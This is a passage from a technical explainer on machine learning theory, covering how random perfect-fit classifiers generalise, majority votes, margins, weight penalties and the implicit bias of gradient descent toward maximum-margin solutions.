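The average volume of solutions at angle θ to the teacher is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is the area of the sphere at that angle, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), so in high dimensions nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to the teacher. The second is the probability that a classifier at that angle fits n random examples, (1 − θ/π)ⁿ, which is higher at smaller angles.

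For α = 10, this product peaks at about 16 degrees, an error of 8.9%. Both factors have exponents that grow with d, so the peak becomes extremely sharp. In 100 dimensions, solutions at 8 degrees, with half the error, are about 4 billionths as plentiful as those at the peak. In 1,000 dimensions, they are about 10⁻⁹⁰ times as plentiful. Solutions with twice the error are rarer still, so a random draw will practically never find a solution much better or worse than those at the peak.

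This calculation explains the concentration but puts the peak in the wrong place, since it averages the volume instead of its logarithm. Gardner's approach corrects this with the replica method, which rests on the identity

ln V = lim (Vᵐ − 1)/m as m → 0.

For a whole number m, Vᵐ is the probability that m independent draws from the prior all fit the same data, and it is much easier to average than ln V. The method calculates the average for whole m and then extends the formula to m = 0. This extension is not rigorous, but mathematicians have since proved Gardner's formula for the volume by other means.

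The calculation gives the overlap R, the cosine of the angle between a random interpolator and the teacher. In the limit of high dimensions, it satisfies

R/√(1 − R) = (α/π) ∫ exp(−Rt²/2) / H(√R·t) · φ(t) dt,

where φ is the density of a standard normal variable (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), H(x) is the probability that such a variable exceeds x, and the integral runs over all real t. The error is arccos(R)/π. Solving the equation numerically gives the second column below. The third column is the error of a majority vote over the whole solution set.

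| Examples per dimension (α) | Random interpolator | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 33.8% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 4.4% |

As α grows, R approaches 1, the integral approaches 2.264, and the angle approaches √(2(1 − R)). The error of a random interpolator is then √2/(2.264α), or about 0.625/α.

*Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon) lists this constant beside two others. The maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the closest training example, has an error of about 0.5005/α. The vote has an error of about 0.442/α, which Opper and Haussler obtained with statistical physics in 1991. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.500 and 0.4417 for these two constants and proves the formula behind the maximum-margin result. Its predictions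 for trained classifiers matched simulations in 1,000 dimensions.

When data are plentiful, the choice of interpolator therefore changes the error only by a constant factor. A random one needs about 41% more examples than the vote to reach the same error, and 25% more than the maximum-margin classifier. Classical worst-case theory guarantees only an error that falls like 1/√α, and at that rate halving the error takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

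### Why a vote beats a single draw

Suppose 80% of the classifiers in the solution set, by volume, label a new input positive. Under a uniform prior and without label noise, the teacher is equally likely to be anywhere in the solution set, so the correct label is positive with probability 80%. The majority label is therefore wrong with probability 20%. A single random interpolator is wrong when it disagrees with the teacher, which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

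If the split is s to 1 − s, the vote's error is the smaller of the two shares, and a single draw's error is 2s(1 − s), which is between one and two times the vote's. No other rule can beat the vote on average, because the vote gives the more probable label for every input, which makes it Bayes-optimal. In the plane, voting over the 50-degree arc is the same as choosing its middle direction, which lowers the average error from 9.3% to 6.9%.

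In high dimensions, we can get the size of the advantage by averaging weights. As Lucibello and Malatesta explain, the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a random member of the solution set, so two random interpolators overlap with each other exactly as much as each overlaps with the teacher, namely R. Take k of them, scale each to length 1, and average their weights. The average still has an overlap of R with the teacher before rescaling, but its squared length is only R + (1 − R)/k, because the parts in which the interpolators differ partly cancel. Scaled back to length 1, its overlap is

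R / √(R + (1 − R)/k),

which approaches √R as k grows. Buhot and colleagues give the same square-root relation for the vote. When R is close to 1, taking the square root halves the distance 1 − R. The angle therefore shrinks by a factor of √2, and 0.625 becomes 0.442.

Averaging even a few random interpolators reduces the error a lot. For large α, the error is about 0.51/α with three and 0.49/α with four, which is close to that of the maximum-margin classifier. The average is itself an interpolator because the solution set is convex.

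The 1997 review *Neural Networks* notes that a simple perceptron cannot carry out the vote exactly. But Buhot and colleagues found a training objective whose minimum is a single perceptron with the same error as the vote in the high-dimensional limit. This perceptron fits all the training data, although some examples lie very close to its boundary, so the best linear classifier isn't the one with the largest margin.

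Engel and Van den Broeck (2012) write in *A Choice of Learning Rules* that the random draw describes the typical solution and suits theoretical analysis, but is hardly the best choice for a practical problem.

The vote's advantage takes a different form when examples are scarce. For small α, the equation for R reduces to R ≈ 2α/π, so the overlap of a random interpolator grows in proportion to α, while that of the vote grows like √α. At α = 0.01, the overlaps are about 0.006 and 0.08, respectively. The choice among perfect fits should matter most in this overparameterised regime, and recent work disagrees about how good the typical one is there.

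### Are good classifiers abundant?

Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, measured the errors of random linear interpolators on two tasks, telling handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST and shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST. Each image has 784 pixels, so d = 784. They drew the interpolators with a sampler designed for regions with flat boundaries, which moves from one solution to another without leaving the solution set. For each number of training examples, they collected 10,000 interpolators and tested them on 5,000 images.

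With 350 training examples (α = 0.45), nearly all interpolators for the digits had a test accuracy of at least 95%. For the clothes, about 60% of interpolators reached 95%, and nearly all reached 92%.

Theisen and colleagues also found bad interpolators by adding artificial examples with misleading labels and running gradient descent on the enlarged training set. The resulting classifiers still fitted all the original examples but misclassified nearly every test image, whereas the typical interpolator classified nearly all of them correctly.

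They repeated the sampling on artificial data from two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each label, in 50 to 1,000 dimensions. At a fixed α, the errors clustered more tightly around a single value as the dimension grew. The same happened on the images when they passed the pixels through a layer of random, fixed ReLU units and added more units. They conjectured that such a critical error exists for a broad range of models and data.

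Their proof covers a much simpler case. Multiply each input by its label (+1 or −1) and scale it to length 1. The proof assumes that every pair of these vectors has the same positive inner product ρ. The errors then concentrate around

ε* = (1 − ρ)/(nρ)

when nρ is large. For ρ = 0.1 and 350 examples, this is 2.6%. All the examples point partly in one common direction, so a classifier that gets many of them right will probably get the next one right too.

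### Typical interpolators when the signal is weak

Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, proved the conjectured concentration for two models of data but reached a much less favourable conclusion about the typical interpolator. Both models have a true direction and a number λ that sets the signal strength.

The first is the two-cloud Gaussian mixture again. The clouds' centres lie on opposite sides of the origin along the true direction, each at distance √λ, and each coordinate has noise with variance 1. The second is the logistic model, in which all inputs come from one cloud centred on the origin. An input with coordinate z along the true direction has a positive label with probability 1/(1 + exp(−√λ·z)), so the labels are noisy, especially near the boundary.

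They prove that, for small enough α, almost all interpolators have nearly the same overlap with the true direction, and therefore nearly the same error. The fraction of exceptions shrinks like exp(−cd) for some positive c. The theorem also gives the decay rate for other overlaps, which shows how rare the better and worse interpolators are.

The study compared the typical interpolator with two efficient methods. The first was gradient descent on the logistic loss, a smooth penalty for wrong or low-confidence labels. The second was a convex program, an optimisation problem in which every local optimum is global. Among classifiers that fit every example, it finds the one best aligned with the average of the labelled examples. The simulation used 3,000 dimensions, a signal strength of 1 and a required margin of 0 (ordinary interpolation). For values of α up to 1, it ran 20 trials with fresh data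 and measured the squared distance to the true direction. Both methods came significantly closer to the true direction than the theoretical value for a typical interpolator, in both data models and at every α tested. By the concentration theorem, only an exponentially small fraction of interpolators can do as well.

A short calculation for the Gaussian mixture explains the gap. When each input is multiplied by its label and the results are added up, the signal grows like n, while the noise, which points in a different direction each time, grows only like √n. The average of the labelled examples therefore has an overlap of √(αλ/(1 + αλ)) with the truth, or about √(αλ) when α is small. A random interpolator is much less aligned with this average, since it only has to classify each example correctly. Its typical overlap with the average is about 0.80√α, where 0.80 is the mean of the positive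 half of a standard bell curve. Multiplying the two overlaps gives about 0.80α√λ for the random interpolator's overlap with the truth.

At α = 0.1 and λ = 1, the full equations of Chen and El Alaoui give a random interpolator an overlap of about 0.07 and an error of 47%, where random guessing would give 50%. The average of the labelled examples has an overlap of 0.30 and an error of 38%. A classifier that used the true direction would have an error of 16%. The convex program is designed to find a solution aligned with the average, and gradient descent changes the weights only by adding weighted sums of the labelled examples. A random draw also has components that are pure noise, in the many directions about which the data contain no information.

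Chen and El Alaoui compare the growth rates directly for the logistic model. The overlap of random picks is at most of order α, whereas earlier work showed that the convex program reaches order √α. The result for the convex program applies in the limit of a very negative margin, where examples may lie a limited distance on the wrong side of the boundary. It supports the simulation but does not prove the same gap for exact interpolators.

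Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to the assumption of equal inner products. In a Gaussian mixture, this assumption can hold only if the distance between the two centres grows with the dimension. With λ = 1 and 3,000 dimensions, the inner product of two labelled examples (before scaling) averages 1 but typically fluctuates by about 55, so it is negative for nearly half of the pairs. Even if we ignore the fluctuations and use the average in the formula for ε*, the result is 1/(αλ), which exceeds 100% whenever αλ is below 1. The formula requires nρ to be large, and here nρ is only about αλ.

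This objection does not affect the measurements on images. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, so the signal is strong, and Chen and El Alaoui agree that the typical interpolator becomes good as λ grows. Theisen and colleagues also judge the typical interpolator against the worst one, while Chen and El Alaoui judge it against what efficient training finds. An interpolator with 95% accuracy is excellent by the first standard but may still be worse than nearly anything gradient descent would produce.

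The concentration theorem holds only for small α. The upper limit on α depends on λ and on any positive margin required, and Chen and El Alaoui give no numerical value, so the simulated comparison near α = 1 may use the formula outside its proven range. They expect the gap to disappear as α increases, because the solution set shrinks until all its members are close to the truth. They place Harel and colleagues' theorem on noisy labels in this data-rich regime. By analogy with the linear model, that theorem's requirement would correspond to n growing at least like d².

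In *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data*, Camilli, Contucci and colleagues (2026) derived upper and lower bounds for perceptrons on a Gaussian mixture at any α. The bounds differ only in the order of two optimisations, and numerical checks suggest that they coincide for common loss functions. But the method requires a smooth, finite loss, and drawing uniformly from the solution set amounts to imposing an infinite penalty for any training error. There is therefore still no proven result for the typical error of a random interpolator at moderate α and fixed signal strength.

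## What does requiring a margin or a small norm do to the choice?

A random interpolator classifies every training example correctly, but its boundary may pass very close to some of them. We can narrow the choice by requiring a margin, which keeps the boundary a minimum distance from every training example, or by preferring small weights. For a linear classifier, both lead to the same solution.

### One problem in two forms

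Let y be an example's label (+1 or −1), x its input, and w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d the classifier's output. The product y(w·x) is positive if the classifier gets the example right. Doubling all the weights doubles this product without moving the boundary, so the definition of the margin divides by the length of the weight vector:

γ(w) = min y(w·x) / ‖w‖.

The minimum is over the training examples, and ‖w‖ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

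We can maximise the margin by fixing the norm at 1 and making the smallest product as large as possible, or by fixing the smallest product at 1 and making the norm as small as possible. These problems are equivalent. If w has norm 1 and its smallest product is γ, then w/γ has the same boundary, a smallest product of 1 and a norm of 1/γ, so the largest γ gives the smallest norm. *Bayes Point Machines* (Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell, 2001) states this equivalence for the support vector machine, the standard maximum-margin classifier. In practice people solve the small-norm version, because it only requires minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints.

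Requiring a small norm restricts the choice of classifier only if the outputs have a fixed scale, because shrinking the weights doesn't change any label. This is also true of a network with L layers of ReLU units and no constant terms. Multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L, so computing its normalised margin requires dividing the output by the norm to the power L.

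### A margin in the 50-degree arc

In the earlier example in the plane, one positive and one negative example leave an arc of perfect fits from 20 to 70 degrees. Suppose both examples have length 1. Each sets one end of the arc, and a direction's margin on that example is the sine of its angle from that end. The overall margin is the smaller of the two, so it is the sine of the angle to the nearer end. It is largest in the middle of the arc, at sin 25° = 0.42. Requiring a margin of sin 15° = 0.26 removes 15 degrees at each end and leaves the middle 20.

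The teacher is again equally likely to be anywhere in the arc. If a pick is t degrees from the middle, its average distance from the teacher is

[(25 + t)² + (25 − t)²] / 100 = 12.5 + t²/50 degrees.

The average of t² is 208 for a pick from the whole arc and 33 for a pick from the middle 20 degrees. The corresponding distances are 16.7 and 13.2 degrees, so the margin requirement lowers the average error from 9.3% to 7.3%. The maximum-margin choice has t = 0 and an error of 6.9%, the same as the majority vote.

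For some teachers, requiring a margin barely helps. If the teacher is 24 degrees from the middle of the arc, a random pick from the whole arc averages 24.02 degrees from the teacher, and a pick with the required margin averages 24 degrees. But 30% of the picks from the whole arc are closer to this teacher than any pick with the margin can be.

Requiring a large margin can increase the error when the examples differ in length, because an example's margin is proportional to its length. Suppose the positive example is three times as long as the negative one. The maximum-margin direction then satisfies 3 sin a = sin(50° − a), which gives a = 11.9 degrees, so it lies 13.1 degrees from the middle, towards the end set by the long example. For a teacher 20 degrees from the middle on the other side, its error is 18.4%, compared with 11.4% for a random pick. Averaged over all teachers, the maximum-margin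 error rises to 8.9%. Once one example is more than about 3.5 times as long as the other, the maximum-margin choice is worse on average than a random pick.

Herbrich and colleagues mention a standard remedy, scaling all inputs to the same length. The maximum-margin classifier is then the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the solution set. This centre can still be a poor choice if the set is long and thin. In *Robust Bayes Point Machines*, Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell propose using the set's centre of mass instead, which they estimate by simulating a billiard ball bouncing around inside the set. In the experiments in *Bayes Point Machines*, this classifier consistently beat the support vector machine when both had zero training error.

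Requiring zero training error can itself reduce accuracy. *Statistical Mechanics of Soft Margin Classifiers* shows that, when a noise-free linear teacher labels the training data, a classifier that makes a small, controlled fraction of training errors can be closer to the best possible classifier than the maximum-margin classifier is.

### Cutting, reweighting and taking the extreme

Requiring a margin of 0.26 excludes part of the solution set, but the choice among the remaining classifiers is still random. Guess-and-check still works, but it takes 18 draws on average instead of seven. Choosing the maximum-margin classifier instead removes the randomness.

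A gentler option is to keep every solution but multiply its probability by exp(−λ‖w‖²), where λ sets the strength of the preference for small norms. By itself, this does nothing to our linear classifier, because the factor depends only on the length of w and the labels depend only on its direction. It starts to matter once we require y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example. A direction with margin γ then needs a length r of at least 1/γ, and its total weight in the plane is

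∫ exp(−λr²) r dr = exp(−λ/γ²) / (2λ),

where the integral runs from 1/γ to infinity. With λ = 0.1, a direction 10 degrees from the middle of the arc is 39% as likely as the middle one, and a direction 20 degrees away is only about three millionths as likely. The average error is 7.4%, close to the result of the cut. With λ = 1 it is 7.0%, which is nearly as good as the maximum margin.

The same λ has a different effect in many dimensions. The factor r in the integral becomes r^(d−1), because there is much more volume at large lengths, and the reweighted prior concentrates near a length of √(d/2λ). For λ = 1 and 1,000 dimensions, that length is 22.4, give or take about 2%. A direction with a margin slightly above 1/22.4 = 0.045 already keeps practically all its weight, so a larger margin adds almost nothing. λ has to grow with the dimension to single out the maximum-margin direction.

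The factor exp(−λ‖w‖²) is also, up to a constant, the density of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. In Bayesian terms, preferring a small L2 norm means choosing this prior, and a random interpolator under it is a draw from the reweighted solution set.

### Margins in the maximum-entropy framework

In the maximum-entropy derivation of random choice, the only constraint was on training error. Jaakkola, Meila and Jebara, in *Maximum entropy discrimination* (1999), add margins to the constraints. They look for a distribution p(w) over classifiers and predict with the sign of the average output. For every training example, the distribution must satisfy

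∫ p(w) y(w·x) dw ≥ 1.

Among all such distributions, they take the one with the greatest entropy relative to a prior p₀. The solution resembles the Gibbs distribution:

p(w) = p₀(w) exp(Σ aᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ)) / Z,

where each example i has a multiplier aᵢ that is at least zero. The multiplier is zero for any example whose average output exceeds the requirement, so typically only a few examples affect the result.

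If p₀ is a standard bell curve for each weight, multiplying it by this exponential only moves its centre from zero to m = Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ. The average output for an input x is then m·x, and the relative entropy is −‖m‖²/2. Maximising the entropy therefore means making ‖m‖ as small as possible while y(m·x) ≥ 1 for every example, which is the small-norm form of the support vector machine. Jaakkola and colleagues also prove this for classifiers with a constant term. Their method still works when no linear classifier fits all the data, though its penalty for errors differs slightly from the usual one.

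So a maximum-entropy argument can lead to the maximum-margin classifier, but only as the centre of a distribution. The constraints apply to the average output, so an individual classifier can violate them. In the plane example, m has a length of 1/0.42 = 2.4, while each weight varies around its centre with a standard deviation of 1. About 32% of the classifiers make at least one training error. A uniform choice among interpolators with a large margin is a different distribution, because every classifier in it must meet the margin requirement.

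The framework also applies to nonlinear classifiers. In a longer report on the method, Jaakkola and colleagues used it to fit two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, one for each class, to breast cancer data. The resulting classifier made 8 errors on 169 test cases. Fitting the same type of distributions by maximum likelihood led to 16 errors, and a linear support vector machine made 10.

### Penalties during training

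Designers usually add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the training loss and minimise the sum. Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, cite a proof that minimising the logistic loss with a very weak L2 penalty gives the maximum-margin solution. A weak penalty lets the weights grow large. Each example's loss is then about exp(−r·γᵢ), where r is the length of the weight vector and γᵢ is the example's margin, so the example closest to the boundary contributes most of the total loss. Minimising the loss therefore favours the weight direction that puts the closest example as far from the boundary as possible. Gradient descent can also reach large margins without a penalty.

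Ge Zhang tested how an L2 penalty affects random choice itself. The network had four hidden layers of eight units and learned to separate two arms of a spiral from 40 points. He estimated the volume of parameter space that each test accuracy occupies at a given loss, then averaged the accuracy over that volume. With λ = 0.0001, the average accuracy at low loss was higher than without the penalty. A benefit at low loss makes sense because the network has 258 parameters, each between −0.71 and 0.71, so the penalty can add at most 0.013 to the loss and has little influence when the total is much larger.

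For larger networks, the results are less clear. Weight decay barely helped in the random-label experiment. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that moderate weight decay can work better than none, but attributes part of the effect to lower rank, meaning that a weight matrix acts in fewer independent directions. Stronger weight decay reduced the rank further, and too much made the weights collapse towards zero.

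Weight decay can also change which solution training finds, even when it isn't needed for a low test loss. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) trained networks to predict numerical values, in some cases from images. With little weight decay, the networks reached low training and test loss but kept noisy internal features. With a coefficient of 0.005, they learned simple, low-rank features instead. Much stronger weight decay raised both training and test loss.

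Weight decay may help partly by letting gradient descent reach a good fit at all. Gradient descent on the plain loss is not guaranteed in general to find a global minimum. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that, for a particular family of networks, gradient descent with weight decay gets close to the set of global minima of the plain loss.

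Weight decay in current practice does not always correspond to a bell-shaped prior. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that large networks usually use decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. This breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) says the theory of why L2 penalties improve prediction is still limited.

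### Penalties on the outputs

A penalty can act on a classifier's outputs instead of its weights. Label smoothing, a common example, trains the classifier on slightly uncertain labels. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses a broad class of such penalties, including the square of the output, for linear classifiers. Without a penalty, the loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as the output grows. With a penalty, the loss has a minimum at a finite output z*, so training pulls all the outputs towards that value and no longer maximises the margin.

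This can be a large improvement. In one model, each input has a signal of fixed size in one direction and random noise in all the others. A weight vector along the signal gives every example an output of exactly z*, so it minimises the loss. If there are more examples than dimensions, no other weight vector does this, and test accuracy is 100%. Unpenalised training needs twice as many examples, because other directions also separate the data when there are fewer than two examples per dimension, which is Cover's threshold.

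If the signal itself varies, the penalty helps only when the noise in the other directions is large enough. The size of that noise still doesn't affect the penalised classifier's accuracy, but it does affect the unpenalised classifier's. Beck and colleagues also tested their theory on image features from a trained ResNet-18 network. Accuracy jumped when they introduced the penalty and then changed little as they made it stronger.

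### Large margins that predict badly

Glasgow and colleagues prove that a nearly maximal margin can guarantee good prediction when a merely large one does not. In their linear model, each input has a signal of +1 or −1 that matches its label, plus noise in the other dimensions. Suppose there are 100 times as many dimensions as training examples, and the noise in each dimension has a standard deviation of 0.2. A classifier that uses only the signal then has a margin of 1, while one that ignores the signal and memorises the noise in the training examples has a margin of about 2.

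In a simplified analysis, the maximum-margin classifier combines a signal classifier with margin 1 and a pure memoriser with margin 2, weighted in proportion to their margins, and reaches a margin of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. On a new input, the signal part contributes 0.45 to the output and the memorised part adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the error is about 0.6%. The pure memoriser has 89% of the maximum margin but an error of 50%. Reversing the sign of the signal part in the maximum-margin classifier gives a classifier that still fits all the training data and has 60% of the maximum margin, but gets 99.4% of new inputs wrong.

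These examples show how bad a large-margin classifier can be, and so why a guarantee that covers every classifier above some margin can be useless. A classifier picked at random from those with a large margin could still do well, because the examples don't establish how much of the solution set the bad classifiers fill.

Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), found a related problem with bounds for networks, many of which grow with the norms of the weights and shrink with the margin and the number of examples. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST digits, updating the weights after each example, until 99% of the training examples had an (unnormalised) margin of at least 10. According to their fitted trend, the test error fell about elevenfold as the training set grew from 128 to 32,768 examples. The bounds rose about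 43-fold, because the norms grew too fast for the extra examples to offset. Larger batches gave better results. Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed cases in which every bound of this general type is nearly vacuous, although the trained classifier predicts well. Their results leave open whether such bounds could work for training with explicit regularisation.

Margins may matter even when a bound based on them fails. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of margins directly in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, by fixing the norm of each layer and training the outputs towards chosen values. They trained pairs of networks on the same 500 MNIST digits with the same target margin, but one network in each pair was also trained to fit 1,000 randomly labelled digits. The two networks had nearly the same distribution of normalised margins on the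 500 shared digits, but test accuracy was 81% without the randomly labelled digits and 35% with them.

Farhang and colleagues drew small networks at random and kept those that classified five digits correctly, then trained a twin of each one to reproduce its outputs on those digits. At some network widths, the sampled and trained networks had clearly different average test accuracy, despite nearly identical margins and norms. The training method evidently affected something that the normalised margin doesn't measure.

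In ordinary training, however, classifiers with larger normalised margins did predict better. Farhang and colleagues varied the margin on 1,000 digits by changing the size of the initial weights, the target outputs, or the normalised margin itself. Test accuracy followed nearly the same curve in all three cases.

They explain this with a model of infinitely wide random networks, in which a larger margin helps because it makes a random interpolator agree more often with the majority vote. If such a network must output +γ or −γ on the training examples, its output on a new input follows a bell curve whose centre is proportional to γ and whose width does not depend on γ. If the centre is one standard deviation from zero, a random interpolator disagrees with the majority vote 16% of the time, and doubling γ reduces this to 2.3%. Averaging the outputs of four networks has the same effect, because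 it halves the width of the curve. In experiments with finite networks, averages of several small-margin networks matched the accuracy of single networks with larger margins.

### The best norm depends on the truth

The L2 norm is only one way to measure the size of the weights. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) compares a broad class of convex alternatives for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each interpolator minimises one of these measures among all the weights that fit the noisy training values exactly.

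If the true weights come from a bell curve and the inputs have no preferred direction, the L2 norm is the best choice. For true weights with variance 1, noise with variance s², and δ examples per parameter, the expected squared error is

s²/(1 − δ) + (1 − δ).

The first term is larger than s², the unavoidable error, because of fitting the noise. The second term comes from directions the data contain no information about. Without noise, a random interpolator drawn from the same bell curve has an error of 2(1 − δ), twice that of the smallest-norm one, because its weights in those unseen directions are random too.

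The best norm to minimise depends on the true weights and the noise. Minimising the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights) tends to set weights to zero. When only 30% of the true weights are non-zero and the noise has standard deviation 0.3, this works better than minimising the L2 norm for some values of δ, but with noise of 0.7 it works much worse. When every true weight is +1 or −1, minimising either the L2 norm or the L3 norm, which uses cubes instead of squares, works better than minimising the L∞ norm (the largest absolute weight) even at the lower noise level, although the L∞ norm looks like a natural choice for such weights.

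The best measure depends on the distribution of the true weights, the noise and the spread of the inputs, which a learner usually doesn't know. The theory covers regression, not classification, but Varma and Hassibi describe earlier experiments in which ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods. Networks trained with a method that favours a small L10 norm, which depends mostly on the largest weights, predicted better than those trained with ordinary SGD, while those trained with a method that favours a small L1 norm predicted worse.

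## Which perfect fit does gradient descent choose on its own?

Gradient descent starts from initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. It often produces small weights or large margins, even though the rule doesn't explicitly require them. The result depends on the loss, the starting point, how the model uses its parameters and the exact rule for taking steps.

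### The perfect fit closest to the start

Suppose a linear regression model has two weights and is trained on a single example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly, such as (5, 0), (3, 1) or (−1, 3). If the loss is half the squared error, each gradient step adds η·r·(1, 2) to the weights, where η is the learning rate and r = 5 − w₁ − 2w₂ is the current error.

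With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and both weights starting at zero, the error is 5 and the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1). This reduces the error to 2.5, and the second step moves the weights to (0.75, 1.5). The error halves with each step, and the weights approach (1, 2), the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm.

The same is true for any number of examples and weights. Every gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if the weights start at zero, they always have the form w = Σ cᵢxᵢ. Suppose training reaches a perfect fit w, and let v be any other perfect fit. Both give the same output on every training input, so their difference d = v − w satisfies d·xᵢ = 0 for every i. It follows that d·w = Σ cᵢ(d·xᵢ) = 0. The vectors w and d are therefore at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

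‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖d‖².

Every other perfect fit is longer than w. This argument requires only that each step is a sum of training inputs, so gradient descent with momentum or small random batches also ends at w, provided it reaches a perfect fit. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) give a version of the argument for matrices in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*.

A different starting point can lead to a different fit. From (4, 3), the initial error is −5 and gradient descent ends at (3, 1). We can split the starting point into 2·(1, 2) and (2, −1). Training shrinks the first part to (1, 2) but leaves the second unchanged because it is at right angles to the input. In general, gradient descent on this loss ends at the perfect fit closest to where it started.

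If we draw the starting weights from a bell curve centred on zero, gradient descent produces a random interpolator with that bell curve as its prior. It corrects the part of the draw that the training inputs determine and leaves the rest unchanged, which is exactly what conditioning the bell curve on a perfect fit does. Shrinking the starting weights towards zero removes the random part and leaves the minimum-norm fit.

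### Weights that grow without limit

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x))), which is always positive. Once a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss without moving the boundary. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite weights, and gradient descent makes the weights grow forever. The direction in which they grow determines the boundary.

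Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it is the maximum-margin direction. If some linear classifier fits all the data and the learning rate is small enough, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. Unlike in regression, the limiting direction does not depend on the start.

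As with a very weak L2 penalty, the examples closest to the boundary dominate once the weights are large. Under the simpler loss exp(−y(w·x)), which is nearly the same as the logistic loss for large outputs, each example pushes the weights in the direction yx with a force of exp(−y(w·x)). If y(w·x) is 5 for one example and 10 for another, the first pushes 148 times as hard. When the weights double in length, the values become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. The direction of the weights therefore becomes a sum of the closest examples with non-negative coefficients, a property that only the maximum-margin classifier has. The output u on the closest examples grows at a rate proportional to exp(−u), so after training time t, u ≈ ln t and the loss falls like 1/t.

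The direction converges very slowly because the weights grow only like ln t along the maximum-margin direction, while the remainder stays bounded. The error in direction therefore shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The earlier input (1, 2), now with a positive label, gives an example. We use the exponential loss, a learning rate of 1 and starting weights of (4, 3). Training never changes the (2, −1) part of these weights, while the multiple of (1, 2) grows. The weights start 27 degrees from the maximum-margin direction and are still 18 degrees away after a million steps and nearly 10 degrees away after a trillion.

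Nacson et al. (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that with a fixed learning rate, no loss in the family they studied makes the gap to the maximum margin shrink faster than 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. With the exponential loss, raising the learning rate as the gradients shrink improves this rate to ln t/√t. Ignoring constant factors, the gap after a million steps is then 0.014 instead of 0.072. If the tail of the loss falls like a power of the output instead of exponentially, gradient descent need not approach the maximum margin.

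Slow growth in the margin may explain why further training helps after the training error reaches zero. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero, and the error on separate validation images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. Over the same period, the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, so using it to decide when to stop would have ended training too early. The theory for linear models predicts this combination of falling error and rising loss, because growing weights make the classifier more confident about the images it still gets wrong.

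### What carries over to networks

A ReLU network with L layers and no constant terms is called homogeneous, because its output scales with the Lth power of its weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin result to this class. They assume that the loss function has an exponential tail and that the training loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee zero training error.

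For the exponential loss, they track a smoothed version of the normalised margin,

ln(1/loss) / ‖w‖ᴸ,

where the loss is the sum over all n training examples. It differs from the true normalised margin by at most ln n/‖w‖ᴸ, so the difference vanishes as the weights grow. Lyu and Li split each movement of the weights into a part that changes their length and a part that changes their direction. They prove that the smoothed margin never falls and that it rises whenever the direction changes. Since the margin can't grow without limit, the changes of direction have to die down.

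Any direction that the weights settle on is then a stationary point of the problem of minimising ‖w‖² while keeping the output times the label at or above 1 for every example. At a stationary point (here, a KKT point), no small change in the weights shortens them, to first order, without violating a constraint. For a linear classifier, the only stationary point is the maximum-margin solution. A network can have many, and Lyu and Li point out that gradient descent can easily end at one that is not the best.

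Gradient descent can miss the largest possible margin even in a network with two ReLU units. Suppose both training examples are positive, have length 1 and lie 140 degrees apart. The largest normalised margin is 0.25, reached when one unit points at each example. Now suppose one unit starts midway between the examples and the other starts in the opposite direction. The second unit outputs zero on both examples, so its gradient is zero and it never moves. The first unit has to fit both examples alone, and the margin approaches only 0.17. Guarantees of good prediction that require a nearly maximal margin therefore don't automatically apply to a trained network.

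The proof for ReLU networks also assumes infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow. The proof for steps of ordinary size requires a smooth network. In Lyu and Li's MNIST experiments, the normalised margin kept growing after the network had fitted the data, even in a network with constant terms. The margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data with a fixed learning rate. It reached about 0.0012, with a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, when the learning rate increased as the loss fell.

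### The same fit through different parameters

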